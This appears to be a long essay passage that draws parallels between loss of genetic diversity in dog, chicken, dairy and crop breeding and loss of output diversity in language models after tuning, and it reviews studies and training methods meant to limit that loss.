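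Tom Lewis and colleagues analysed all 215 dog breeds that the Kennel Club recognised, from 1980 to 2014, and found that inbreeding generally rose fastest in the 1980s and 1990s. The rise slowed after 2000, when Britain relaxed its quarantine rules and breeders could import dogs more easily. Breed standards had not changed much, so the slowdown shows how much the supply of unrelated mates matters.

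Dogs as a species have kept much more variety than any one breed. Heidi Parker and colleagues estimated in 2004 that differences between breeds made up about 27% of the genetic variation in purebred dogs. Greyhound and pug judges favour opposite shapes, so each group of breeders reduces variety within its own breed while the breeds become more different from each other. Holstein breeders in different countries, however, select for broadly similar goals and exchange semen, which spreads the same families across those countries.

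### Commercial chickens

A few companies breed most of the world's commercial chickens. They keep selected pure lines and cross several of them to produce the birds that farmers raise. These crossbred birds are not especially inbred, even if each pure line is. Heterozygosity in these birds is therefore a poor measure of how much variation the companies hold.

In 2008 William Muir and colleagues estimated how many alleles are completely absent from the commercial lines. They tested 2,580 birds, 1,440 of them commercial, at 2,551 places in the genome, and used the whole range of breeds to reconstruct the allele frequencies of a hypothetical ancestral population. The commercial pure lines lacked at least half of the ancestral diversity.

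Commercial chickens lack rare alleles mainly because the breeding companies started from very few breeds, chiefly the White Leghorn for white eggs and the Cornish and White Plymouth Rock for meat. Selection within the companies' lines contributed less. Muir's group concluded that a company could recover variation lost within its lines by crossing them all with one another, but could not recover the rare alleles that the founding breeds lacked.

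Counting missing alleles shows a much greater loss of diversity than measuring heterozygosity does, because it gives rare alleles the same weight as common ones. An allele at a frequency of 2% adds only 0.04 to heterozygosity at its place in the genome, where two equally common alleles would give 0.5. Common alleles matter most for progress over the next few generations, but a rare allele becomes important if it protects against a new disease, and nobody can predict which one will.

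Selection has kept working despite the missing half. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised meat chickens from lines preserved since 1957 and 1978 alongside a 2005 commercial line, all on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kg, the 1978 birds 1.8 kg and the 2005 birds 4.2 kg. As in the Virginia lines, a narrow genetic base left plenty of variation in growth.

### Crops

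Plant breeders cross elite varieties with one another and farmers buy the best of the results, so crops might be expected to show the steepest losses of diversity. Many accounts of modern farming describe a steady decline in crop diversity through the twentieth century. In 2010 Mark van de Wouw and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis of 44 papers on eight field crops, most of them on wheat, that compared the DNA or other molecular markers of varieties released in different decades.

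The study found no substantial long-run decline in the diversity of released crop varieties. Diversity fell by 6% between the 1950s and the 1960s, and it appears to have recovered after the 1970s. Trends were similar across regions and between wheat and the other crops.

Crop breeding records are strong evidence that repeated selection need not narrow what breeders produce. Plant breeders keep bringing in material from other countries, old varieties and related species, so their populations are less closed than those of dog breeds. Many programmes also breed for different climates and uses. Selection still removes variation within each programme, but new crosses can replace it.

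That result, however, starts with varieties that professional breeders released, after farmers in many regions had already replaced their landraces, the local varieties they had grown and saved for generations. A landrace is a mixture of genetically different plants, whereas a modern wheat variety is almost uniform, so replacing one with the other removes variation within the field without changing the number of varieties. Christophe Bonneuil and colleagues accounted for this in a 2012 study of wheat in one French district and found that diversity declined markedly over the twentieth century, even though farmers had more varieties to choose from.

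A count of released varieties also doesn't reflect how much land each one covers. Ten unrelated varieties grown on equal areas have an effective number of 10, under the formula geneticists use for alleles. If one of them covers 85% of the land and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number is 1.4. Farmland can become uniform even when a plant breeder's catalogue stays diverse, because farmers make the final selection and tend to choose the same few varieties.

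### The corn blight of 1970

Uniformity in a single feature can endanger a crop that is diverse in most others, as happened with American maize in 1970. Nearly all US maize farmers grew hybrids, which seed companies produced by crossing two inbred lines. To keep the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself, workers had to remove the tassels, the male flowers, from each of its plants. In the 1940s, breeders in Texas found maize that produced no working pollen, which made this expensive job unnecessary.

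The trait came from the mitochondria, small structures that supply cells with energy and carry their own DNA. A maize plant inherits them only from its mother, so a company could use repeated crossing to give any seed line Texas mitochondria without changing its other genes. By 1970, about 85% of the US crop had Texas mitochondria. The hybrids still differed in their other genes, and farmers could choose among many brands.

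That year, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north from the Gulf states. Its toxin damaged Texas mitochondria but had little effect on other types. The protein that made plants with Texas mitochondria male-sterile also made them vulnerable, because it opened pores in the mitochondrial membrane when the toxin was present. The United States lost about 15% of its corn crop, worth around $1 billion, and some southern fields lost more than half.

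Measures of average diversity would have given little warning of the blight, because one uniform feature hardly changes an average over thousands of genes. Similarly, the mean distance between a language model's outputs can hide an error that they all share. Direct evidence came from the Philippines, where researchers had reported in the early 1960s that maize with Texas mitochondria was unusually susceptible to the blight. American trials at the time did not show the same weakness because the new strain was not yet common there.

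Uniformity makes such losses larger partly because all the plants fail together. Suppose each type of maize has a 2% chance per year of catching a disease that destroys half of it. The expected loss is 1% of the crop however many types farmers grow. But if they grow a single type, they lose half the harvest about once in fifty years, while with ten equally common types and independent diseases, a typical bad year destroys only 5%. Real epidemics make uniformity worse than this, because a fungus that can infect one field can infect the next, and each infected field produces more spores.

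The US corn crop recovered quickly. Seed companies still had lines with normal mitochondria, so they went back to removing tassels by hand and machine. Most of the Texas-type corn was gone from American fields within about two years.

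## Diversity measured in language models before and after tuning

Unlike most breeders, a language model's developer always has an unselected control, because tuning a copy leaves the base model unchanged. If the developer publishes the base model and a checkpoint from each training stage, other researchers can give them all the same prompts and see where variety is lost. In most of these comparisons, a tuned model's answers to a prompt are much more alike than its base model's. Researchers disagree more about which stage causes the loss and how much of it matters.

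### Early comparisons of training stages

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following, using two base models. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than the supervised models, especially inputs least like the training data, but their outputs were much less varied.

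*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured the spread of next-token predictions separately from the variety of finished outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected these two measures differently, so the choice of measure can change which stage seems to reduce diversity.

Later work paid more attention to supervised fine-tuning. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that pass@k fell quickly during this stage while single-attempt accuracy rose, and that reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity to models neglecting rare patterns in the tuning data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining. They note that researchers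 often mention this loss but have seldom tested it formally.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of answers from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. Semantic diversity is again the mean distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to a prompt.

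The checkpoints belong to three lines trained from the same base model. The Think line reasons at length before it answers, and its fine-tuning examples all came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly. Its fine-tuning started from the Think line's fine-tuned checkpoint and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

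| Line | Diversity left after supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | 93% |

These percentages are averages over the 15 tasks, relative to the base model. On the Vendi score, the base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16, and the finished Think and Instruct models about 1.8. All the models used a sampling temperature of 0.6. The base model's developers recommend 1.0, and the lower setting reduced the base model's diversity by about 11%, so the comparison slightly understates the loss.

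On every task, the Think line lost between 45% and 80% of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct line was less consistent. On school mathematics problems, preference optimisation raised its diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

Most of the RL-Zero models hardly improved, so their 93% does not show that reinforcement learning can improve a model without narrowing it. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Similarly, a herd keeps its variation if the breeder barely selects. One RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, became much better at programming and solved about two thirds of one set of tasks. Its outputs overall were as varied as the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied, with a mean distance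 between them of 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model.

The largest loss also came at supervised fine-tuning under a different measure. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured diversity in the older OLMo-2-7B without embeddings. A separate base model is given ten answers in a row, and the score is low if the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict. A correction for coherence keeps random text from scoring high. On 150 everyday prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference optimisation and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the fall came at supervised fine-tuning, though some of that may be due to the prompt format, because only the tuned models were prompted with a chat template.

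### Few teachers and few founders

Because supervised fine-tuning only imitates examples, the Think line's loss at this stage resembles a founder effect more than selection. Two unrelated founders that are not inbred pass on 75% of the source population's expected heterozygosity. If the founders come from two unrelated, fully inbred lines, the new herd keeps only 50%, because two random gene copies come from the same line half the time and then always match. The same calculation applies to mean embedding distance. If two teachers each always gave one answer to a prompt, and a model imitated both perfectly and equally often, the mean distance between the model's answers would be half the distance between the teachers' answers.

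The Think line kept 38%, which would fit two teachers that each give repetitive answers and also resemble each other. Karouzos and colleagues describe the two as coming from related training lineages, but they did not report how varied each teacher's answers were. The calculation therefore shows how the mechanism could work but does not confirm it.

A model can regain some of the diversity it loses in tuning, as the Instruct line did. Its fine-tuning started from a checkpoint with 38% of the base model's diversity and ended at 62%, restoring about 40% of what the Think line had lost. Breeders get a similar result by crossing unrelated animals into a herd with little genetic diversity. The new training examples probably helped because they came from more sources, but they also left out the reasoning and covered different tasks, and retraining a model that has lost diversity may itself have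 some effect.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested the effect of narrow examples more directly. They fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories, divided equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models tuned on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

The same group found that adding more examples from the usual tuning data reduced diversity further. Repeated crossing to one narrow breed is a closer parallel than a founder effect, because each generation replaces half of the remaining original genes. A founder effect does not fit because a herd with more founders keeps more variation.

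Selection still accounts for part of the loss. The teachers were tuned models, so their examples passed on the effects of earlier selection. In the Instruct line, preference optimisation then removed more than a third of the diversity that remained after fine-tuning. The two lines finished with nearly the same diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. That conclusion rests on a single pair of lines. If it holds more widely, broader examples will do little to preserve diversity in the final model unless developers also change the later stages.

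### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and this loss of variety is desirable. To separate it from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured the distance between all 16 answers, then between only the correct ones. The table gives both distances for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column is the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

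| Task | Base: all answers | Base: correct | Instruct: all answers | Instruct: correct | Share of the fall that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions about format (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
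| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among programs that did not work. On IFEval, where a prompt might ask for a text with exactly three paragraphs, nearly all of it was among acceptable answers. Karouzos and colleagues give similar shares for most tasks, but for MBPP they attribute 38% of the loss to reduced variety among correct programs, which is hard to reconcile with their published distances. A separate comparison of program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP, with a mean distance between correct programs of 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

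The method probably understates how much diversity is lost. It covers only prompts that a model answers correctly at least twice, so the base model's figures come mostly from easy problems, where correct answers tend to be alike anyway.

Losing variety reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it added only 0.4 percentage points to the Think model's 93%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception.

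After tuning, the models could still solve about as many mathematics problems. With 16 attempts, the base model solved 94.8% of the school problems at least once, and the Instruct model solved 95.2%. In algebra, the share rose from 75.6% to 81.2%. These mathematics results therefore do not show the fall in pass@k that Dang and colleagues found, although it might appear with many more attempts. On TruthfulQA, however, the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once fell from 28.5% to 19.3% in the Think line.

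Diversity fell by almost 80% in the Think line on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. The diversity of stories fell by 63% in both lines, but another language model, acting as judge, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Users cannot easily undo the loss by changing how the model answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that switching off the Think models' reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, but their own figures for summaries show otherwise. With reasoning off, the distance between the finished model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose sharply for news articles. The judge rated these summaries much worse, so the extra variety may come mostly from mistakes.

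### Model size and story writing

Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller tuned models. They credit the NoveltyBench benchmark with the first report of this pattern. In their test, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion wrote stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers measured variety by calculating the entropy of the labels.

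The tuned models wrote more varied stories when asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories in one reply, but their stories remained less varied than those of the base models. Larger models still wrote less varied stories under most of these prompts, but size made little difference when Llama models wrote several stories at once.

Springer and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely a model fits its tuning data. The models that predicted this data best wrote the least varied stories, and larger models usually fit better. The explanation is plausible, but the Qwen and Llama models had also gone through preference tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In the group's own models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, the entropy of the stories did not clearly decline with size. It was 6.86 at 0.6 billion parameters, 6.64 at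 1 billion and 6.88 at 2.5 billion.

The group's remedy separates the choice of subject from the writing. During pretraining, a short list of labels precedes each passage, giving its topic, location, characters and similar features, so the model learns to produce varied labels. The fine-tuning examples carry labels too, but the model is trained only to write a good response to the labels it is given, not to predict them. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates labels, perhaps with Baghdad as the location, and then writes a story to fit them.

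At 2.5 billion parameters, this method raised the entropy of the stories from 6.88 to 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap with an ordinary base model, which scored 8.56. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The method worked much less well without labels in pretraining, so a developer cannot just add it when tuning an existing base model. Nobody has yet shown that it works at 70 billion parameters, where the loss of diversity is largest.

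A base model is also not always the right standard for stories. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four 32-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoints the openings of 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and compared their continuations with the originals. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style had six times the human variance from story to story. The variance fell to 0.84 times the human level after supervised fine-tuning and to about half after preference optimisation. By this measure, a tuned model would match the human level with only 17% of the base model's variance, but the final model kept about 9%.

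The base model also expressed too much emotion, and the final model too little. About 20% of sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. The tuned model also wrote almost the same way whether the opening came from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop or a free publishing website. The share of sentences that expressed surprise, curiosity or conflict differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the three human collections, but by only 3.3 points between the model's continuations of them. Wheat lost diversity in a similar way when farmers replaced different local landraces with the same modern varieties.

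### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies narrow towards the same answers. If each company's model instead narrowed towards different answers, users could recover variety by switching between models, much as dogs remain varied as a species although each breed is narrow. The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail.

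When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Between two different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared whole phrases. Two other models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but this is weaker evidence because both came from Qwen.

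Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other more than unrelated texts do. They found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from a shared subject and format. But answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs, so some excess similarity remains. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say how unusual this excess is.

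Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked each model 50 times for a metaphor about time, and another model recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%). Some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. There is about a 72% chance that two of these answers drawn at random would both use a river.

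These numbers are inconsistent with a detail of the original study, which described two main groups of metaphors, rivers and weavers. But they support its broader claim that models from competing companies often choose the same idea. Time is an unusually favourable example for that claim, because it was among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Their results also show that different prompts can raise diversity, at least as measured with embeddings.

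Neither study separates the effects of tuning from those of pretraining on similar text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text generated by other companies' models. In that case, competing models would resemble Holstein populations in different countries, which stay similar because breeders exchange semen.

### Why measures of diversity disagree

Tuning can make a model's wording more varied while its ideas become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording by counting distinct short sequences of words and adjusting for length. On story prompts, this score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

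A third measure, based on whether outputs contradict each other, hardly changed for these stories. Two stories can contradict each other about their characters and still have the same theme and mood. On contested questions, contradictions could mean that a model presents several points of view or that it is inconsistent, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists further disagreements between published studies. Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning increased variety in vocabulary but reduced it in sentence structure and meaning. Shypula and colleagues found that programs written by models after preference tuning varied less in wording and structure but, counting only valid programs, varied more in what they did. These two results are compatible because a base model whose programs mostly fail produces few useful alternatives,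 however different the failures are.

Human-written test sets give some guidance on which diversity measures to trust. Khoriaty and colleagues used sets of five texts in which people had written either five different continuations of a prompt or five paraphrases of one continuation. On the version of the test where wording helped least, counting distinct word sequences distinguished the two kinds of set 51% of the time, no better than chance. Sentence embeddings did so 85% of the time, and the group's own prediction-based score 79%. Embeddings therefore measure diversity of ideas much better than word counts do, at least for short texts.

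The measured loss of diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. In *Narrative Flattening*, supervised fine-tuning removed 86% of the variance in style across stories with different openings, but only 17% of the variance among five continuations of the same opening. Preference optimisation then reduced the variance among continuations to roughly 40% of the base level. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused most of the loss across different openings, while preference optimisation caused most of the loss among continuations of the same one. Li and colleagues warn that their measuring tools, trained mainly on web text, may exaggerate distances to literary writing. They did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat.

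To judge tuning methods designed to preserve diversity, researchers usually measure wording and embeddings, but good scores on these measures can miss repetition in plot. In *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026), models tuned with such methods still wrote stories that converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. The likely cause was that tuning amplified an unstated preference in the training signal. Choosing a tuning method by its embedding score is like selecting dairy cattle on an index that omits fertility, because the score can improve while a trait outside it gets worse.

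## Limiting the loss while selection continues

To preserve variation, breeders usually change the selection rule so that they lose less variation for the same gain, rather than stop selecting. Most of these rules have a counterpart in model training, but some counterparts act on a different quantity. A KL penalty, for example, measures how far a model has moved from an earlier version, and a model can stay close to that version while giving answers that are nearly identical to one another.

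### Optimum contribution selection

Truncation selection ignores kinship. If the three highest-ranking bulls are brothers, the breeder uses all three. Optimum contribution selection, which dates from the late 1990s, works out how much each candidate should contribute to the next generation. It maximises

$$c'g \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}c'Ac \le C$$

Here $c$ lists the candidates' shares of parentage, which add up to one, and $g$ lists their estimated breeding values, so $c'g$ is the expected breeding value of the offspring. The matrix $A$ holds the relationship between each pair of candidates, which is twice their coancestry, so half of $c'Ac$ is the parents' mean coancestry, weighted by their shares of parentage. $C$ is the highest mean coancestry the breeder will accept. Instead of setting a limit, the breeder can subtract a penalty, $\lambda c'Ac$, from the gain. *The effect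 of genomic information on optimal contribution selection* uses this version and varies $\lambda$ to find the highest gain possible at each level of coancestry.

Suppose three candidates have breeding values of 10, 10 and 8. The first two are full sibs, with a relationship of 0.5, and the third is unrelated to them. None is inbred, so each has a relationship of 1 with itself. The table does not account for the candidates' sexes.

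| Shares of parentage | Gain, $c'g$ | $c'Ac$ | Score at $\lambda=1$ | Score at $\lambda=4$ | Score at $\lambda=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half from each sib | 10 | 0.75 | 9.25 | 7.00 | 5.50 |
| Half from one sib, half from the third candidate | 9 | 0.50 | 8.50 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 5/14 from each sib, 4/14 from the third candidate | 9.43 | 0.46 | 8.96 | 7.57 | 6.64 |

The unrelated pair yields one unit less gain than the two sibs but lowers $c'Ac$ by 0.25, so it is the better choice once the penalty per unit of $c'Ac$ exceeds 4. Using all three candidates in unequal shares gives more gain than the unrelated pair and a lower $c'Ac$. A breeder who only decides which animals to use, and then uses them equally, will miss this solution.

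In early simulations, optimum contribution selection achieved up to 60% more gain than truncation selection at the same rate of inbreeding, according to *A fast Newton–Raphson based iterative algorithm for large scale optimal contribution selection*. Later simulations mostly show smaller benefits, though they often let both gain and inbreeding vary. *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values* followed a population for 50 generations. Limiting the inbreeding rate to 0.5% when selecting males raised total gain by 2.3% and lowered inbreeding by 10%. Penalising kinship without a fixed limit raised gain by 4.5% and lowered inbreeding by 26%, but it reduced short-term gain by up to 0.15 genetic standard deviations.

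In *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs*, optimum contribution selection changed genetic gain by −1.0% to +2.1% and cut the rate of inbreeding by 3% to 10%. *Genomic-Based Optimum Contribution in Conservation and Genetic Improvement Programs* found that limiting inbreeding to 1% per generation gave about the same result as truncation selection, while a 0.5% limit roughly halved genomic inbreeding for slightly less gain. *Restructuring breeding programs 2* simulated both methods and found comparable genetic progress. The size of the benefit probably depends on how strongly a plain ranking would have favoured a few families.

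Breeders cannot always use the ideal shares. In *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised*, Henryon, Ostersen and colleagues (2015) simulated six restrictions, five of which ruled out some possible shares. They found that optimum-contribution selection still produced most of its long-term gain.

The measure of relationship used to limit inbreeding also affects genetic gain. Henryon, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared pedigree and DNA relationships in *Pedigree relationships to control inbreeding in optimum-contribution selection realise more genetic gain*, and found that pedigrees gave more gain at the same true rate of inbreeding, 1%. This is probably because DNA relationships also count matches at the genes under selection, so penalizing relationship discourages the changes the breeder wants.

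### Similarity penalties and KL penalties

A penalty on the similarity of a model's outputs has the same form. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $S(y,y')$ the similarity of two outputs. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \lambda\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,S(y,y')$$

Probabilities replace shares, rewards replace breeding values, and similarities replace relationships. If three answers have rewards of 10, 10 and 8 and the first two have a similarity of 0.5, the best probabilities at $\lambda = 4$ are again 5/14, 5/14 and 4/14. The penalty in effect lowers each output's reward by $2\lambda$ times its average similarity to the model's other outputs.

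Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, analyse an equivalent objective, which adds $\lambda$ times the average dissimilarity $d(y,y')$ of two outputs to a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Without the extra term, a model that always gives one correct solution does as well as a model that gives many. With it, the best model gives only correct answers and uses every distinct way of reaching them, provided that

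$$0 < \lambda < \frac{1}{2D_{\max}}$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest dissimilarity between any two outputs. The upper limit keeps the bonus from paying for mistakes. Moving a small amount of probability, $\varepsilon$, from a correct answer to a wrong one costs $\varepsilon$ in reward and adds at most $2\lambda D_{\max}\varepsilon$ to the bonus. The result also requires solutions of the same kind to be more alike than solutions of different kinds.

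The KL penalty measures how far a tuned model's output probabilities move from the reference model's, not how much its outputs differ from one another. Suppose the reference model gives two unrelated answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Two random outputs then match 82% of the time. A tuned model that gave each answer half the time would lower this to 50%, but its divergence from the reference would be 0.51 nats, so it would be penalized for becoming more varied. A similar rule in breeding would penalize every departure from the founder herd's allele frequencies, even when a rare useful allele became more common.

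A similarity penalty and a limit on mean coancestry therefore act on the same kind of quantity, the average resemblance between two random draws. But a breeder can set a bull's share directly by ordering semen, while a developer can change an output's share only through training. A similarity penalty can also discourage the resemblance between answers that comes from being correct, much as a penalty on DNA relationships can discourage the resemblance between animals that comes from sharing favorable genes.

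### Extra weight for rare variants

Breeders who select on DNA markers score each animal by adding up the estimated effects of the variants it carries. A rare favourable variant can easily disappear before selection makes it common, because few candidates carry it and those that do may score badly on other genes. Some breeding schemes therefore give rare variants more weight by dividing each effect by the square root of the favourable variant's frequency. A variant with a frequency of 4% then counts for five times its estimated effect, and one with a frequency of 64% counts for 1.25 times.

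In 2010 Jean-Luc Jannink tested this kind of weighting in simulations based on 192 barley breeding lines. Ordinary marker-based selection gave fast early gains but lost many favourable alleles and soon reached a plateau. Extra weight on rare favourable alleles made them common sooner, which at first increased the genetic variance, and led to more long-term gain.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to pick training pairs for language models. Ordinary direct preference optimisation often takes the best-scoring answer as preferred and the worst as rejected. The new method first collects the answers with rewards close to the highest and those with rewards close to the lowest, then prefers the rarest of the good answers and rejects the most common of the bad ones. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model or the use of uncommon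 words.

The group first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people with a name, a birthplace and a job. The untuned model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After ordinary preference optimisation on freshly generated answers, an average of 8.5% of the names, cities and jobs in 10,000 attempts were unique. With the new method, the figure was 54.1%. The paper describes this as a 45.6% improvement, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and the new figure is more than six times the old one.

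On a second task, listing five keywords for a story, one version of the method produced keywords with 74.6% more variety and 6.4% lower quality than ordinary preference optimisation. The advantage in variety shrank when the original Llama model turned the keywords into full paragraphs, which had 15% more distinct words and 2% lower reward than those from ordinary preference optimisation. The variety figures count words or attributes, so the stories may differ less in plot than in vocabulary.

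*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more direct form of rare-variant weighting, which divides an answer's reward by its current probability. If two correct answers each earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, their scaled rewards are 2 and 10. Training favours the rarer answer until the scaled rewards are equal, when the probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how close the model stays to its reference.

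GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards too, using the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. They pick one good answer, $z$, as an anchor and give every answer above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$ is then the same for every good answer, so all of them are equally likely. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a solution that the reference model writes a thousand times less often than the anchor needs a bonus of only 0.007. After the KL penalty is subtracted, the net reward for a good answer is a constant minus $\beta\log\pi(y)$, which rises as the answer becomes rarer in the tuned model. The method therefore responds to current frequency, as the breeders' weighting does.

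In the group's test with the numbers 1 and 2, ordinary training had almost always settled on one number, but many runs with rescaled rewards produced both about equally often. The results for open-ended chat were less clear. With Qwen3-1.7B, the better version of the method scored 1.60 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.62. But semantic diversity was 0.193 with both methods, below the base model's 0.220. Making individual texts equally likely may not help much here, because one idea can be worded in thousands of ways.

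EVOL-RL, the training method that Zhou's group built on their analysis, trains a model without an answer key. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Solutions with that answer receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and other valid solutions receive between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a solution receives more if it is less similar to the rest of its group on average and to its nearest neighbour in the whole batch, but even the most novel minority solution receives less than any majority solution.

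The group compared EVOL-RL with TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority and ignores novelty. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests, EVOL-RL scored 5.3 percentage points higher on pass@1 and 11.8 higher on pass@16. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with TTRL on the 2024 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, lowered its pass@16 on the 2025 problems from 30.0% to 18.5%. Training it with EVOL-RL instead raised pass@16 from 30.0% to 42.0%.

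The novelty reward accounts for only part of that difference. Without it, pass@16 was still 37.4%, because EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on how fast rare tokens can become more likely. Removing only the entropy bonus lowered pass@16 to 27.8%. EVOL-RL rescales novelty so that the most unusual solution in each group gets full credit, even if all the solutions are nearly the same. Its pressure towards variety therefore does not change with how much variety remains, unlike the penalty in optimum contribution selection.

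Like the breeders' weighting, all these methods favour what is both good and rare, but they apply the weight to complete answers. A breeder can keep an ordinary cow for one rare variant and combine that variant with other good ones in her descendants. An unusual answer with one good idea and several mistakes scores badly under all the training methods above, and ordinary tuning has no mating step that could combine the idea with good parts of other answers.

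### Crosses with outstanding offspring

Plant breeders often make many crosses, raise numerous offspring from each and keep only the best. For this purpose, the average offspring matters less than the top few. The usefulness criterion, which Schnell and Utz introduced in 1975, ranks crosses by

$$U = \mu + i\,h\,\sigma_g$$

where $\mu$ is the expected mean of the offspring, $\sigma_g$ is their genetic standard deviation, $h$ is the accuracy of selection among them and $i$ is the selection intensity. Suppose one cross has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has 9 and 2. If the breeder keeps the top 5% with perfect accuracy, the selected offspring average 12.1 in the first cross and 13.1 in the second. In 2017 Christina Lehermeier and colleagues found in simulations that choosing crosses by usefulness increased genetic gain. The criterion makes variation valuable for the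 next round of selection but does not limit inbreeding over many rounds.

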